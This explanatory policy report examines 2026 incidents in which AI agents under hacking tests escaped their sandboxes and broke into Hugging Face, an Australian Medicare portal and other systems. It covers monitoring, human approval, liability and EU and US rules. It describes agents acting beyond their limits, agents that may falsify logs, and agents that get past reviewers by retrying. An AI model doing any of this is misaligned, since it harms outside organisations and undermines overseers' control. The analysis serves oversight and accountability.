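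The share of blocked actions also isn't the chance of preventing harm. Blocking one essential step may stop an agent that needs ten steps to do damage, while an agent that keeps trying variations may get past a reviewer that blocks two actions out of three. To guard against repeated attempts, the product's reviewer asks the user what to do after blocking three actions in a row. If blocks were independent, the chance that any given three consecutive actions would all be blocked would be 29% at Mythos 5's rate, 17% at Opus 4.7's, and only about 1 in 2,900 at the research model's. Real blocks probably come in clusters, so these figures are only a rough guide. In an unattended test, there may also be no user to answer.

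The cyber classifiers on Anthropic's products would have blocked all three incidents, because they react to instructions that describe an offensive hacking exercise. For the same reason, testers can't leave them on when measuring hacking ability. Anthropic also reports that its new monitors for sandbox escapes reliably catch what the models did. But it built those monitors after the incidents, so their success on these records is weaker evidence of how they would handle something new.

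An operator can foresee that a reviewer will examine every action it covers, but not which harmful actions it will miss. A network rule that blocked access to all outside machines would have stopped the research model, even though its actions looked like a normal exercise.

### Live monitoring and human approval

Live monitoring tracks a run as it happens and alerts staff or stops the run when something looks wrong. It can limit how long misconduct lasts, which would have helped at AISI, where the activity continued for days, but it can't guarantee that nothing harmful happens before the alert. OpenAI aims to generate alerts within 30 minutes, according to SiliconANGLE. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run for Anthropic, which lasted at most about 34 hours. An agent working at that pace would take more than 25 actions in half an hour, and these could include sending an email.

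Monitoring also takes a lot of computing capacity. OpenAI's system uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Human approval gives an operator the firmest control over particular actions, as long as the agent has no way around it. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists approval for high-impact or sensitive actions among the Australian recommendations. Limiting approval to these actions keeps the requests few enough for people to read carefully. AISI could have required approval only before an agent opened an account, wrote to someone or published something. It catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, so a person could probably have reviewed each one carefully, although legitimate requests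 would have added to the number.

The approver can't foresee how outsiders will respond, and she may also misjudge what she is approving. The malicious change in AISI's incident looked like an ordinary repair, so someone who read only its title might have let it through. The maintainer caught it by examining the code. In the invoice job, a clerk approving a change of bank details learns little from the agent's explanation if the agent has been reading a fraudster's letter. She should phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

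## Who is responsible when a test environment is not what it was said to be

Suppose the finance manager never meant to open a live connection. A contractor built a supposedly sealed copy of the company's systems and told her that its mail reached only simulated suppliers. But the contractor had left the real mail server connected, and overnight the agent threatened ten real suppliers with legal action. The manager had judged the possible effects before starting the system, as people in the weapons debate expect a commander to do, but she had relied on a false description.

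Several people could have prevented this, and blaming one of them doesn't clear the others. The contractor made the false statement. The company's engineers could have checked it by sending one test message from inside the sandbox to their own address. If a clerk saw a supplier's angry reply at midnight and let the agent run until morning, he is responsible for much of what it sent after that.

### Developer, tester, supplier and operator

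In the incidents of 2026, the developers chose to run their models without the usual safeguards. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had also disabled monitoring meant to catch agents acting outside their sandbox. The article argues that "whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." But nobody can measure a model's full hacking ability with every safeguard on, so a more workable rule is that whoever removes one safeguard has to make sure the remaining ones work.

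In the tests that Irregular built, the tester left the network open and Anthropic had no set process for checking it. Each company relied on the other. Anthropic's August practices should make fault easier to assign, because a tester who promises to verify the network before every run and then skips the check has clearly broken that promise. AISI, by contrast, had opened the connection on purpose, so it couldn't say that anyone had misled it about the network.

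The supplier of a flawed component has a better defence. OpenAI's agents got out through unknown flaws in the package mirror, but the mirror's maker sold software for storing packages, and OpenAI chose to use it as part of a barrier. The supplier would bear much more responsibility if it had known of a flaw and kept quiet, or had advertised the product as a way to contain hostile programs.

Once operators have been warned, a mistaken belief no longer excuses them. OpenAI's on-call staff received such a warning in June and let the run continue. The warning did not fully reach the company's incident response leaders, but a company can't easily excuse itself by saying its own staff failed to pass a warning on.

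Contracts can settle in advance who checks the environment and who pays if it fails. In a commentary on the attack, the law firm Lewis Silkin gives its legal opinion that companies should vet vendors carefully and have robust contracts with them. Such contracts mainly help the companies that sign them. Hugging Face was not a party to any agreement between OpenAI and its suppliers, so no such agreement could limit what Hugging Face may claim.

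### Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm

People who run a test that goes wrong can argue that they are responsible only for harm they could reasonably have expected, and that they could not have foreseen harm to outsiders because they believed the environment was sealed. This argument is most persuasive for the earliest case, in January 2026, when no developer had publicly reported anything similar. It is also somewhat persuasive for OpenAI in July, since its agents used flaws that nobody knew about.

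The argument that a company could not have foreseen an agent getting out of its test environment is much weaker after the disclosures of July and August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported that agents under test had attacked real organisations, so anyone who now runs a hacking test knows that the barrier around the test environment may be open or may break. OpenAI itself described such incidents as "something we expect to become more commonplace" in a statement quoted by Lewis Silkin, so it will find it hard to claim that the next one was a surprise.

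The largest developers had warnings even earlier. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some sandbox escapes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied models and confidential information for the report.

A developer may be liable even if nobody could have predicted this particular flaw in the mirror, because courts often don't require such specific foresight. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, and an explosion badly burned a boy. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable even though the explosion was not. By analogy, a tester would need to foresee only that an agent might get out and attack someone, though a court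 might not accept the comparison.

A tester can foresee a harm without being at fault for it. A tester who checked the network from inside, added a second barrier and watched the run live may have taken every reasonable precaution, yet the agent could still escape through an unknown flaw. Any outsider it harmed would then bear the loss, unless the law imposed strict liability, which makes people pay for harm from certain dangerous activities even when they were careful. The argument for strict liability is that only the tester chose the risk. However, it might discourage the safety tests that reveal what a model can do.

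### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks such as loss of control and cyber offence, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July.

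The European Commission says that on 9 October it held a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents. The panel's members include Hjalmar Wijk, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the meeting that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the topics of the requests as security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Under security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

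Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiries to the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The AI Office sent its requests after it found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

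Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use.

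The exemption might also cover some agents in an attack but not others. The Hugging Face attack involved two models. OpenAI did not intend to release the main one, but it had publicly released the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, by the time it disclosed the attack.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data. A regulator could say that a hacking test on the open internet took place in real-world conditions, whatever was written in the prompt. The developer could answer that it meant to run a simulation. The outcome may depend on whether the definition applies to the environment as it was or as its builders believed it to be.

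Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, thinks the EU regulator can act against US-based laboratories, and that refusing a request for information or answering it misleadingly is "finable on its own". If she is right, a developer risks a fine if it describes its sandbox carelessly to the Commission, even if the exemption protects the test itself.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act treats tests

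US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but the bill might not have required OpenAI to report that attack.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires large developers to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. Four kinds of event count:

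- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

All of them count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. Someone who wanted the July attack reported could argue that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks is structured even if the agents get out of the environment.

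The Secretary can order a shutdown only after finding that a covered incident has occurred, and the duty to preserve the model's weights and activity records begins only with such an order. Under the exception, an escape that counted as part of a test would therefore not require a report, permit a shutdown order or start the duty to preserve records. The duties also apply only to companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a specialist tester would probably not have to file a report of its own.

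Some exception for tests is sensible because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and without one, every successful escape in a benchmark such as SandboxEscapeBench might have to be reported. Congress could keep the exception for events whose effects stay inside the test and remove it once an agent interacts with an outsider's system. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters may not have considered a test that affects outside systems.

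In the legal commentary *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier argue that it is unclear who should order an AI shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, now chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants the AI kill switch bill passed before the new Congress begins.

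### The Australian Medicare portal

People other than regulators also need to know about an incident. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the portal.

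OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, to report that a model had found a way to run instructions on the server and had read files there, and to offer a briefing. But it sent the email to an inbox for public security tips, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

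OpenAI therefore may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of the 83 days before the email, but it did know for at least 29. Better monitoring could shorten the first period. The second is harder to defend because it depended only on OpenAI's decision to tell someone. The Australian government was also slow, although a call to a named official might have avoided most of that nine-day delay.

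The harm seems to have been limited. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent took both public and non-public files, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late disclosure, and that three other government systems may have been compromised. The breach led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for AI safety legislation, which the government wants to introduce in 2027.

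AISI was much quicker. It briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, on the day it detected its own incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. A government body can reach its own government more easily than a foreign company can, but delay matters because an owner who doesn't know about a break-in can't fix the vulnerability or check what else got in through it. Under the 15-day limit in the draft US bill, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. But that report would have gone to Washington, and the bill doesn't require developers to tell the organisation whose system an agent entered.

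### Independent investigations and the records they need

METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious ones. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then look for causes, such as training runs that rewarded similar behavior, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies address them.

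METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones to establish basic facts sooner. The outside investigation at OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the company's response, so investigators could learn a good deal about the agents but little about who should have stopped them.

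METR's questions are mainly about why an agent misbehaved. To decide who is responsible, an investigator also has to compare how the environment was described with how it actually ran, which requires records that a transcript doesn't contain.

| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Contract, test plan and prompts | What each party said about the environment, and who had agreed to check it |
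| Network rules, credentials and software versions, with every change dated | What the agent could reach, and since when |
| Results of connection tests before the run | Whether anyone had good reason to believe the environment was sealed |
| Traffic logs kept outside the sandbox | What the agent contacted, even if it falsified its own logs |
| Alerts, and what staff decided about each | When the operator knew enough to stop the run |
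| Messages to affected organisations | How long those organisations went without a warning |

In the invoice job, a dated test message that came back undelivered would support the finance manager's claim that she had good reason to trust the contractor. If the engineers' change log showed that someone connected the real mail server an hour later, the investigator would know whom to ask next.

Repairs must not destroy these records. Wiping a compromised server, as OpenAI did with the package mirror, is normal practice, but engineers should copy it first. The copy has to include shared services as well as the agent's container.

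The attacked organisation also holds part of the evidence. Hugging Face rebuilt its own timeline from about 17,600 logged events. Its staff first tried to analyse the logs with Anthropic's models, but safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands. They then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for cyber defenders, but a smaller victim may have neither that access nor the staff to run a model itself.
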